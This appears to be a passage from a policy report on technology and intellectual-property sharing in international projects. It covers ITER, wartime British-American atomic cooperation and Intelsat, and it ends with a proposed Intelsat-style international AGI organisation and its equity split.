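Members may use technology they generate or receive under the treaty "solely for peaceful purposes" (Article 20(1)) and may not pass it to anyone else to make nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful purpose (Article 20(2)). Nuclear weapons can contain tritium, one of ITER's two fuels, so fusion research involves some materials and skills with military uses.

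The rule binds the member that created the technology as well as those that receive it. For example, the US government has a licence to use its suppliers' inventions in any field, but that licence does not entitle it to use them in weapons. France must continue to follow Article 20 after it takes over the reactor for dismantling.

But members keep the right to use technology for their own purposes if they acquired or developed it independently of ITER. If Japan had developed a magnet for warships before joining ITER, it could keep using the magnet in warships even if a version went into the reactor. A Korean laboratory that received details of the magnet through ITER could use them only for peaceful purposes.

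Article 20 provides for no inspections. Members must take "appropriate measures" to implement it and consult one another about problems. Under the treaty, a member that suspected a partner of military use would have little means of proving it, and would have to use the same procedure as in a dispute over a licence fee.

### When members disagree

Disputes over background technology follow the same route as those over licence fees, and neither side can force the other into arbitration (Article 25). The chair of the ITER Council normally mediates, but if the chair comes from one of the members in the dispute, a council representative from an uninvolved member takes over. The mediator consults the other members and then recommends a solution, which the treaty does not oblige anyone to follow.

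This makes a promise of best efforts hard to enforce. Suppose Korea asks for the German heat treatment and Europe replies that the company refused both a licence and a sale. Korea would have to show that Europe could have tried harder, and the evidence would mostly be in correspondence Korea has not seen. Even if the mediator agreed with Korea, Europe could decline arbitration and do nothing more.

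Contracts with suppliers are easier to enforce. Under the Bruker contract, either side could take an unresolved dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. But Korea would not be a party to such a contract. Under the model clauses, a supplier must give other members access to its background patents when Fusion for Energy, Europe's ITER agency, requests it. Korea's access therefore depends partly on whether the agency will press a European company on behalf of a possible competitor.

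### Would firms supply ITER without these limits?

The main argument for protecting background technology is that the best suppliers might otherwise stay away. A company that earns most of its income from other customers would have little reason to give its central process to seven governments in return for one €24 million order. ITER would then have to buy from less experienced manufacturers, or pay for someone to develop the process again. AI developers would be similarly concerned about bringing their existing models and code into a joint project.

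Fusion for Energy evidently expects companies to worry about this, since it assures them in a presentation that they keep full ownership of their background technology. Oak Ridge's terms also cover subcontractors that refuse the required data rights. The supplier must report the refusal and wait for permission before awarding the work. Neither document shows how many companies would have refused to supply ITER under broader sharing rules.

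Governments had their own reasons to limit sharing. The United States would have found it hard to join a project with China and Russia if membership had overridden its export controls. Without Article 20(5), the seven members might have had to either form a smaller group or share much less technology.

The argument against these limits is that they can leave members without the knowledge they most need to build their own power plants. Patents and drawings show what to build, but often not how to make it reliably or at a reasonable cost. If suppliers keep that knowledge secret, a member can pay its full share, receive every licence the treaty promises and still spend years learning to make a component that its partners already make. Companies with more experience before joining ITER can keep more of their knowledge to themselves.

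The protection for secrets seems justified, but the treaty could have given members a firmer right to the components. Oak Ridge requires American suppliers to either license a secret or sell the component for public fusion research, with waivers for difficult cases. A similar treaty rule would have assured members of supply in most cases without forcing companies to reveal their methods. Members that wanted the methods would still have had to negotiate for them or develop their own.

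## What ITER's members have received so far

ITER's members have so far shared documents, software and apparently a small number of inventions. Much of the practical knowledge from building the machine stays with the companies and laboratories that made each part. So members with the same rights have probably learned different amounts, depending on which parts they built and how much they were spending on fusion at home.

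### "~9% for 100%"

The United States pays about 9 per cent of ITER's construction costs and gets access to all of its technology and scientific data, according to *Project History* by US ITER, the office that manages the American contribution. It can also propose and run experiments, and American universities, laboratories and companies design and build parts of the machine.

The slogan is about right for scientific results but overstates access to technology. In its fact sheet *ITER Project* (2024), US ITER claims full access only to "ITER-developed technology", which leaves out whatever suppliers already had or developed elsewhere. Even when a supplier invents something for ITER, American users can count on a free licence only for publicly funded fusion research.

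Newer versions of the slogan drop the word "technology". US ITER's *ITER Value* (2025) offers "100% of ITER science and intellectual discovery", and its *Project Update* (2026) "Access to 100% of ITER information and science". The change may be only stylistic, since the 2025 leaflet still lists know-how and intellectual property among the gains for American industry. The leaflet also mentions the higher American share of operating costs, which the slogan leaves out.

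The slogan also omits ITER's rising total cost. The US Congressional Research Service has reported an increase from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian summary of an *Economist* article.

US reviewers of ITER have paid more attention to cost and science than to technology rights. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined whether the estimated cost and completion date of the American contribution were reliable, and how much of the US fusion budget went to ITER. In 2016 the Department of Energy recommended that the United States stay in ITER for the time being and reconsider before the 2019 budget.

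A National Academies committee was more positive in 2018, judging ITER the most cost-effective way to gain experience with a burning plasma (one that fusion reactions keep hot) at the scale of a power plant. But it also wanted a national research programme leading to a compact pilot plant, so it evidently did not think access to ITER's results would be enough for the United States to build a power plant.

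### From a declaration to a licence

Sharing begins when bidders for ITER contracts declare their existing technology on the ITER Organization's *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024). They must sign and return this form even if they have nothing to declare. The ITER Organization and any other contractors involved can then see what each company is bringing to the work.

During the contract, the company declares anything new. European laboratories had to sign a declaration for each report or other item they owed under the contract and make another at the end, according to Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property and Information Issues* (2010).

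The declarations go into ITER's central database, which also contains publications and any licences members have granted, as Takano explained in 2016. A member that finds a useful entry can ask for a licence. An Intellectual Property Board inside the ITER Organization monitors the database.

The domestic agencies' intellectual property specialists meet every year. At their first meeting in person, they compared procedures and training programmes. The ITER Organization showed them the database it was developing, according to Maas in *Progress on intellectual property management*. The two-day meeting in 2016 covered the state of the database, publications and a progress report from each member.

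One entry came from Hyun-Kook Shin of Korea's domestic agency, who worked on the converters that turn alternating current into direct current for ITER. Three people used to assemble each stack of components by hand. Shin designed a clamping jig, now patented, that let one person do the job faster. Other members building converters can ask for a licence, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members share inventions and solutions*.

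The database held 33 records when the ITER Organization published that article. The article is undated but appears to be later than Takano's, which would put it at least ten years after the members signed the treaty. The database mixes several kinds of record, so the number of new inventions may have been well below 33. The ITER Organization wrote that the pace was "accelerating", but a later total is hard to find, as is any count of licences granted. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how often members use one another's inventions.

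The number may be so low because engineers solved most problems with methods they already knew, or because suppliers failed to recognise or declare their inventions. Kijung Jung, then head of Korea's domestic agency, said that getting everyone to share took education, training and incentives, and that the rules could be very unfamiliar to staff and suppliers. His agency appointed an intellectual property officer and trained suppliers to upload their declarations. The agency's host institute also paid inventors.

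Korea had at least four patents from its ITER work by then, perhaps because its engineers were unusually inventive, or just because it was better at recording what they did.

### Learning by building

A member that builds a component learns things that its partners cannot easily get from the database. Russia's Efremov Institute, for example, made conductors that carry up to 75,000 amperes and switching equipment for ITER's magnets. The institute has agreed to send specialists to France to get the equipment working, according to the Russian trade site RusCable. The first group should arrive in early 2027, and the work should finish in 2031.

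Anatoly Krasilnikov, who heads Russia's domestic agency, said Russia would use the experience in its own fusion projects. Other members may eventually receive the manuals and test results, but only the Russian team will have spent years finding out why a particular switch does not work with the rest of the machine.

US ITER makes a similar case to American taxpayers. Companies in 46 states have contributed to ITER, and among the benefits the office lists practical experience, trained workers and proven manufacturing capability, none of which comes from the treaty's licences.

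The members have put up with an inefficient division of work, which also suggests that they value the work itself. Antena 3 reported that Michel Claessens, a scholar of ITER, said each country had insisted on making critical components. Six members share the work of making the magnets, for instance.

But know-how sometimes spreads beyond the country that paid for it. Europe paid for five sections of the reactor chamber, and US-based Westinghouse helped make the last of them, World Nuclear News reported. Korean engineers' experience also helped the European team, and neither exchange required a patent license.

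Companies can also gain from ITER's know-how by hiring its suppliers. Jack Cohen of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company developing a tokamak, told a 2025 workshop that his suppliers already knew fusion and ITER. "I cannot overestimate how much that makes my life easier," he said, according to the ITER Organization's *We can go so much faster together*. He added that a large share of his company's spending went to ITER suppliers.

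Cohen's company gets better components this way, but it may not learn how to make them. Better components may be enough for a company that only wants to build a power plant, but a government that wants to manufacture the whole plant at home would also need to know how to make them.

### Did China gain most?

Some people say China has gained more from ITER than any other member. This is hard to test because there seems to be no public study comparing what the seven members have learned.

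China has had plenty of opportunity to learn. It is responsible for 18 packages of components and had finished making and delivering seven of them, according to slides from the Worldwide Industrial Fusion Network (2025). By December 2024 it had received about 68.5 per cent of the credit due for its contribution. These figures don't measure how much China learned or whether other members learned less.

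China also has a large fusion programme where it can use the knowledge. According to the Russian outlet Vesti, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said China's state fusion programme receives $1 billion a year. An engineer who has made magnet components for ITER can go on to work on a Chinese machine. Countries that build little fusion equipment of their own have fewer jobs for such engineers.

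But the best argument against giving ITER most of the credit is that a country spending $1 billion a year on fusion would probably make rapid progress anyway. China also had expertise before the treaty. It completed EAST, a tokamak with superconducting magnets, in 2006, the year the members signed the ITER Agreement.

China has both received and contributed knowledge. EAST's scientists have run experiments to support ITER's new research plan, according to a list of conference papers in the IAEA's *ITER Organization*. ITER's other members can use the published results without having paid for EAST.

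Korea pays the same construction share as China and has the same rights. It too had its own superconducting tokamak, KSTAR, which it was already building when it joined the ITER negotiations in 2003. Its companies made chamber sections and power converters for ITER, which gave them experience that few others have. Korea's case suggests that a small contributor can do well if it gets difficult work and already has people who can learn from that work.

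If China has gained more than any other member, the most likely reason is that it was investing heavily in fusion at home, not that ITER gave it better access. Europe's experience supports this explanation. Europe has paid for far more of ITER than China has, but according to Antena 3, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, said that Europe's commercial fusion activity was lagging and that its bets on fusion were largely tied to ITER.

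### How private companies get ITER's knowledge

When the members signed the treaty in 2006, the private fusion industry barely existed. When the ITER Organization invited companies to a workshop in May 2024, more than 30 attended, and many wanted an easier way to get information. David Kingham of Tokamak Energy, a British company, said it had been "challenging" to get information from ITER and that his company had relied partly on personal contacts with its scientists. Companies worried about paying to repeat tests that ITER had already done.

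The ITER Organization's *ITER enters a shared-information era* describes two obstacles to sharing the project's documents. There were an estimated one million or more of them, without an adequate central catalogue. Many also contained background intellectual property owned by others, so staff had to assess them before release. Because these documents combine suppliers' existing technology with ITER's own work, the limits on sharing that technology also slow access to ITER's work.

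In November 2024 the ITER Organization launched a project to help private companies, with a help desk for their requests. A company asks for particular documents, and staff check whether they are subject to export controls or contain other people's intellectual property. The company then signs a user agreement (Coblentz 2024, *Launch of the Private Sector Fusion Engagement project*).

ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents in this way by April 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*. That would be about 1 per cent of the million, or less if a document sent to several companies was counted more than once. The 10,000 figure does not show whether companies got the documents they most wanted.

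Only companies based in member countries can use this service. They usually have to define a specific technical need and go through their domestic agency. Fusion Energy Insights warned smaller companies against making ITER's help critical to their plans.

ITER also helps companies by publishing software and engineering knowledge. In late 2025, after the owners of background technology had agreed, it released two sets of simulation software that anyone can now use and modify. It has also published the first chapters of an engineering handbook on ITER's design and the lessons from building it, and planned to release the rest by the end of 2026.

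A few companies have closer links to ITER. The California company TAE Technologies has a cooperation agreement with the ITER Organization on research into heating plasma with beams of neutral particles. Although TAE's machine is a straight tube and ITER's is a ring, TAE scientist Sergei Putvinski listed at least five areas of ITER's work relevant to TAE's machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems and China's ENN have completed the formal steps to send staff to expert meetings on tokamaks.

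Delays were one reason for this new openness. Laban Coblentz of the ITER Organization told Fusion Energy Insights that ITER's managers had expected to finish the machine first and pass on the knowledge afterwards. When the schedule slipped, they needed to show that the project was already useful. But before the 2024 workshop, Science|Business reported that some people in the private sector doubted there was much to learn.

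### Britain and other non-members

Britain lost access to ITER's building work before it decided to stay outside the project. Its 2020 trade agreement with the EU envisaged that it would remain in ITER through Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for the project. The agency expected this to take effect within six months, after which British companies could have signed new contracts.

British companies were still unable to bid for ITER contracts in September 2023, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023). "We've been locked out of ITER for three years," said Nick Walkden of the Fusion Industry Association, adding that many high-value contracts had been awarded in that time. The British government concluded that the effects of this absence were irreversible and chose to spend up to £650 million by 2027 on its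 own programme.

Britain could still seek a cooperation agreement with ITER, as Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan have done, but every member, including Russia, would have to consent. Greg De Temmerman, a former coordinating scientist at ITER, said that full members get access to the project's intellectual property by default, while countries with cooperation agreements negotiate access project by project. Countries with these agreements also have no vote.

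For now, a company's location determines much of what it can get:

| What a fusion company wants | Based in a member country | Based only in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal ITER documents | On request, after screening | Not eligible |
| Expert meetings on tokamaks | Yes, after formal steps | Not eligible |
| New ITER contracts | Can bid | Generally no |
| Open-source software | Yes | Yes |
| Published handbook chapters | Yes | Yes |

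Britain has kept some access through other partnerships. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Fusion Futures end of year report 2024 to 2026* (2026) lists £11 million of work with EUROfusion, Europe's joint fusion research programme, in each of 2024 and 2025. The authority has also signed a memorandum with Princeton's fusion laboratory, a partner in the American contribution to ITER. The memorandum covers staff exchanges and joint work on ITER's measuring instruments, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

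These arrangements depend on partners wanting to work with Britain, which has more than 60 years of fusion research to offer. Its government is also spending heavily to remain a useful partner. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *A New Energy Revolution* (2026) sets out more than £2.5 billion of funding over five years, about half of it for a prototype power plant. A country without Britain's laboratories or budget would find it harder to replace membership with separate agreements.

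### Valuable results are still to come

The members have not yet had to share an invention worth billions, and ITER's main experiments are still years away. The inventions and documents ITER has shared so far are useful, but an owner loses little by letting others use an invention such as a clamping jig.

A discovery that every commercial plant needed, such as a new way of controlling plasma or processing tritium, would be harder to share. If a supplier made the discovery, its government might face pressure to restrict exports. If the ITER Organization's own staff made it, each of the seven governments would see its competitors receive the same advantage. Nothing that has happened so far shows how the governments would behave.

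Private companies may also make some of these discoveries first. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that private investment in fusion rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025, according to Antena 3. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to produce its first plasma by 2027. The treaty would give the members no right to a company's discovery unless the company made it under an ITER contract.

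## Britain and Canada in the wartime atomic bomb project

ITER's members have not yet had to share anything that would change the balance of power between them. Britain and Canada were in a harder position in the 1940s, when they helped the United States build the atomic bomb. They had written promises of cooperation from US presidents, but within a year of the war's end Congress passed a law that stopped most of the sharing. Britain then built its own bomb, relying heavily on what its scientists had learned in America. It regained broad access to American weapons designs only in 1958, after it had tested a hydrogen bomb.

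### What Britain and Canada brought

Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Other physicists had assumed tons. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in as little as two years.

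Britain had the most to bargain with in August 1941, when the Americans offered to create a joint project, but its officials did not reply. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little or nothing to contribute to a merger. The Americans went on to spend nearly $2 billion and employ almost 130,000 people.

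After the merger, James Chadwick led a British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Other British scientists worked on enriching uranium in New York and Berkeley. Canada supplied uranium and hosted the Montreal Laboratory, where British and Canadian scientists designed heavy-water reactors. Britain also helped reopen the world's richest uranium mine, in the Belgian Congo, where British investors held 30 per cent of the mining company. All the Congo's wartime uranium went to the United States.

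### The Quebec Agreement

Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. This gave Britain, on paper, a veto over American use of the bomb.

Under the fourth clause, the President would specify the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, because the Americans bore the "heavy burden of production". Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the President considered "fair and just". The Quebec Agreement thus let the country that paid the most decide what its partner would receive. Europe pays the most for ITER but gets no better rights to its technology than the other members.

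Churchill later interpreted this clause narrowly. He told Parliament that it covered only advantages the United States had gained from its own research, plants and spending, according to Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates. Britain had remained free to develop atomic power from its own resources.

The agreement also set different rules for different kinds of information:

| Information | Rule for sharing |
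|---|---|
| Anything discussed by the Combined Policy Committee and its immediate technical advisers | Complete exchange |
| Scientific research and development | Full exchange between people working on the same part of the field |
| Design, construction and operation of large plants | Case-by-case arrangements, if they would help finish the bomb sooner |

Britain's rights were weakest for the plant information, which it would need most if it wanted to make its own bombs. A British physicist working on uranium enrichment could learn what American colleagues in that field knew, but had no right to the plans of the reactors that made plutonium, the other material used in bombs. The test was whether sharing would speed up the wartime project, so Britain's peacetime plans were not a reason to share.

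The Combined Policy Committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. It agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. According to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), Churchill had proposed the Canadian seat because of Canada's part in the project, and sent Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy of the agreement after signing it. Canada did not sign the agreement, which gave it only the seat.

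### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

The Quebec Agreement left it unclear whether Britain and the United States would keep sharing information after the war. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note, or aide-mémoire, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It provided that the two countries would continue to collaborate fully on military and commercial uses after Japan was defeated, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was much more generous than the Quebec Agreement, since it covered commercial uses and neither country was supposed to end the arrangement alone.

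But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the note did not bind his successors. The American officials responsible could not find an authenticated copy. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy, which a trusted officer had flown out to him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, still questioned whether the note was genuine. The American copy turned up years later in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently misfiled it because the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", sounded related to naval guns.

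### What "full and effective cooperation" meant

In November 1945 Harry Truman, the new president, signed a memorandum with King and Clement Attlee, Britain's new prime minister, in which all three said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. By the following spring, Truman and Attlee disagreed about what the memorandum meant.

Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman replied that the phrase in their agreement covered only basic science. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's State Department summary of the dispute, nobody had told Truman that the phrase meant helping Britain build a plutonium reactor, and he would not have signed if they had. Attlee also complained that the Americans cooperated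 readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain.

Truman's interpretation fits the Quebec Agreement, which treated plant designs separately, while Attlee's fits the Hyde Park note better. Britain probably had the stronger moral case, but its best evidence was that private note from Roosevelt, who had since died.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

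Congress then took the decision away from Truman. On 1 August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It created a category of "restricted data", covering atomic weapons, their materials and atomic power, and barred the government from sharing this data with other countries, including allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

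The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) also banned exports of plutonium and enriched uranium. It aimed to share industrial information once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its use for destruction. It also aimed to run the programme consistently with the country's international arrangements, but Congress had not seen the wartime arrangements and so could hardly allow for them.

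McMahon said publicly in 1952 that his committee had not known the nature of the wartime agreements when it drafted the law. Churchill had shown him the Quebec text that January, and claimed that McMahon told him, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard (1954)).

It is less certain that Congress would have voted differently. Churchill reported the remark after McMahon's death, while defending himself against critics. Congress also learned of the agreement in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and kept the main restrictions for years.

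Attlee said he had assumed that the American government would tell its legislators. Churchill thought Attlee should have confronted the legislators with the agreement, but Churchill had kept it from Parliament. Even the War Cabinet had not learned the details. He did not publish the text until April 1954, six years after the two governments had replaced it.

### Uranium as leverage

Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Under a July 1946 arrangement, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain had no production reactors yet and built up far more ore than it could use, while the Americans were running short. In November 1947 the United States reopened negotiations, mainly to obtain Britain's stocks and a larger share of the Congo's output.

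In January 1948 the three governments agreed a new arrangement, the *modus vivendi*. The United States got most of the available ore, in return for an exchange of information with Britain and Canada in nine areas, as far as national laws allowed. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, which ended Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Arneson acknowledged that in practice the Americans shared less than Britain wanted, and called the 1946 Act the "inhibiting factor".

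The Americans resumed negotiations with Britain because of the uranium, but American law limited what they could share. In October 1951 Congress allowed some restricted data to go to other countries if the President approved and its atomic energy committee was notified. Even so, Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that there was still no agreement to exchange information on designing or making atomic weapons.

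### The American case for restriction

The Americans had reasonable grounds for caution. They had paid for nearly all the large plants. An enemy could easily attack Britain in another war, so American officials were reluctant to help build plutonium reactors there. They were also negotiating at the United Nations over international control of atomic energy. The UN Charter would have required them to register a new agreement with Britain, and they feared that publishing it would damage the talks.

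Espionage was the most serious concern. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory, was arrested for spying. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, also turned out to be a Soviet spy.

The Act came too late to protect the secrets these men had already passed on. But Fuchs later worked in Britain's own atomic programme, so if the Americans had kept sending Britain their newest designs and production data, the Soviet Union might have received some of those too. An American government could reasonably have trusted Britain's intentions and still doubted its security. That was a stronger argument for tighter controls on who saw the secrets than for cutting off an ally almost completely.

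### What Britain kept and what it lost

Britain kept its people and much of their knowledge. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an aircraft, led the design of the British bomb. Cockcroft, who had run the Montreal Laboratory, became head of a new research establishment at Harwell. British staff at Montreal designed Harwell's larger research reactor, which started up in July 1948, and their experience later helped with the reactors that made plutonium. Canada, which chose not to build a bomb, kept the pilot reactors the Montreal Laboratory had designed.

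Britain lost access to American documents, materials, plant designs and operating data. The scientists who had worked in the United States recommended plutonium for Britain's bomb because it was a more efficient explosive. But they did not know how to design the reactors to produce it, and they did not know enough of the chemistry and metallurgy to extract it. In 1946 Lord Portal, who ran the British programme, heard that technical problems had all but shut down the American plutonium reactors. Groves advised him not to build a plutonium reactor, but Britain built two, without the American data that would have helped it judge the risk.

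The early estimates give some idea of the cost:

| Project | Estimate |
|---|---:|
| Harwell research establishment | About £1 million to build, plus £500,000 a year |
| Reactor and separation plant, enough for 15 bombs a year | About £20 million |
| Uranium enrichment plant | £30–40 million |

These were planning figures and excluded weapons design and testing. Ministers nearly rejected the enrichment plant as too expensive, but Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and insisted on having it "whatever it costs", one official later recalled.

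In January 1947, British ministers formally decided to make a bomb. Britain tested one on 3 October 1952, seven years after the Americans, and the Royal Air Force received its first in November 1953. By then the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb. Churchill learned important facts about that test from a *Manchester Guardian* report of an American congressman's speech (Hansard (1954)).

### The return of cooperation in 1958

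Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb of its own design in November 1957. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August, after going before Congress. It covered information on weapons design and manufacture, and the sale of a nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, according to Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*. A 1959 amendment let Britain buy weapons components, but not complete warheads, and let the two countries transfer nuclear materials to each other.

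Even then, Britain did not get everything. For much of the classified information on weapons, the treaty text published by the United Nations lets the country holding the information decide whether its partner needs it. The version amended to 2014, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, still contains that rule.

The 1958 agreement has lasted far longer than the Quebec Agreement, perhaps partly because Congress had a chance to examine it. But by 1958 the United States also had less to lose by restoring Britain's access. Britain had paid to develop much of the technology itself and could already make hydrogen bombs, so withholding American designs would not have stopped it.

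### How ITER's promises differ

ITER's members have firmer rights because every party approved a published treaty. No member depends on a president's private note, and legislators can check what their government has promised before passing a law that conflicts with it. ITER's licences also continue if a member leaves, whereas Britain mostly had a promise of future information, which the Americans could stop sending.

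Publication would not fully protect allies in an AGI project. The ITER treaty is subject to members' export control laws, and a future Congress could restrict exports of model weights. Allied researchers who worked on the project would still take home much of what they had learned about training. But they could not reconstruct the weights from memory, just as Britain's physicists could not bring home plutonium.

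Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that allies would have leverage over a US-led project because they supply chips, chipmaking equipment, researchers and energy. Britain's experience suggests that some of these would give more lasting leverage than others. Its early research gave it little bargaining power once the Americans had it, but the Americans needed new uranium every year. The Netherlands, which makes advanced chipmaking machines, might therefore keep its influence longer than an ally that mainly contributed ideas.

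## Intelsat and the proposal for an AGI organisation modelled on it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first communications satellite system to cover the whole world. The United States led it and at first had most of the votes, because ownership and votes depended on how much each member invested in the system and used it. But members had equal rights to inventions, so the smallest investor could use what Intelsat's contractors invented on the same terms as the United States. In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought proposed an AGI organisation modelled on Intelsat. Forethought's draft treaty keeps the unequal votes but includes no right to use the project's inventions.

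### Who owned the satellites

President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. The United States could have built one alone, but it wanted partners, largely because a jointly owned system would win more friends in developing countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It also needed other governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

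The founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) made members joint owners of the satellites and control equipment, in proportion to what each had paid. Each member had votes equal to its share. The negotiators estimated the first shares from international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls. Including domestic calls helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 61 per cent, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each.

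The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone, and nothing could pass without it. For fourteen more important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so it also needed some European support. For some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not decided after 60 days, so Europe could not block them indefinitely.

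Forethought gives the American starting share as 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's annex gives 61, which must be right. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the total, reducing the other members' shares proportionally. Forethought agrees that the United States could never fall below half, but a starting share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9, while 61 would have fallen only to just over 50.

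The United States got these terms partly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), entered into force in February 1973 and made Intelsat itself the owner of the satellites. Each country's signatory, either the government or a telecommunications company, normally held an investment share equal to its percentage of all use. A signatory that accounted for 3 per cent of use put up 3 per cent of the capital and had a 3 per cent financial interest in Intelsat. If its use rose to 4 per cent the next year, it paid for the extra share. Every user paid the same rate for the same type of service.

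Votes on the board of governors still largely followed investment, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them. To pass a substantive decision, the board needed either four governors together holding two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever their votes. The United States had lost its veto, since an American governor with 40 per cent could stop the others from reaching two-thirds but would have needed three more governors to block the second route.

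### Inventions made under Intelsat contracts

Article 17 of the Operating Agreement that accompanied the 1971 treaty covered inventions and technical information. If Intelsat paid for work that involved significant research or development, the contractor normally owned whatever it invented but had to disclose it to Intelsat free of charge. Intelsat could pass the invention on to its signatories and to others in member countries. They could use it free of charge with Intelsat's satellites and the earth stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, they had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner.

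Suppose an American company invented a better antenna while working for Intelsat. Kenya's signatory could build the antenna into an earth station that used Intelsat's satellites without paying the company, but it would have to pay a fair price to use the antenna in a separate radio network.

Article 17 also required Intelsat to treat all signatories alike. A signatory with the minimum investment share, 0.05 per cent, had the same right to the antenna as the United States. Intelsat is therefore, like ITER, a precedent for equal technology rights among unequal contributors.

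The two treaties are generous in different places:

| Use of a contractor's invention | Intelsat | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| In the project's own system | Free | Free |
| Publicly funded research elsewhere in the same field | Fair and reasonable terms | Free |
| Commercial use elsewhere in the same field | Fair and reasonable terms | No-less-favourable terms |
| Uses in other fields | Fair and reasonable terms | Encouragement only |

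Intelsat was already a business, so free use within its system had commercial value from the start. Its rule on price was also firmer than ITER's. ITER's wording might let an owner charge an exorbitant fee as long as it quoted every member the same one, but Intelsat's rule did not allow this.

Intelsat also went further than ITER on existing technology, for which ITER often requires only best efforts. Article 17(d) required Intelsat to obtain rights, on fair and reasonable terms, to technology that a contractor had used directly in the work. This requirement applied only if members needed that technology to use the new invention effectively and the contractor was entitled to license it.

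The board could waive some of these rules in exceptional circumstances, such as when a contractor had already made conflicting promises to another company. Legal disputes between signatories, or between a signatory and Intelsat, went to binding arbitration, whereas arbitration at ITER requires both sides' consent.

A right to documents did not give every member practice in building satellites. Under the interim agreement, Intelsat spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. A country whose companies could not compete might have received the designs but learned little about manufacturing. Forethought also notes that American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. Intelsat could succeed without much of that information because armed forces kept separate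 systems for classified communications, but military and civilian uses of AGI would be harder to separate.

### The equity split for an AGI organisation

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

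Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could join later.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---:|
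| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to later members, including companies | 23% |

Founding members would invest in proportion to their equity. If the other eight split their 15 per cent equally, each would have just under 1.9 per cent and would invest about $3.6 billion for every $100 billion from the United States. The organisation would divide half the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries in good standing and the other half among them by population. A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked members.

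Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founding member of the proposed AGI organisation, so that China could join. Intelsat had a similar problem. Taiwan's government left in December 1976 and the People's Republic of China joined in August 1977, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

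### What members would receive

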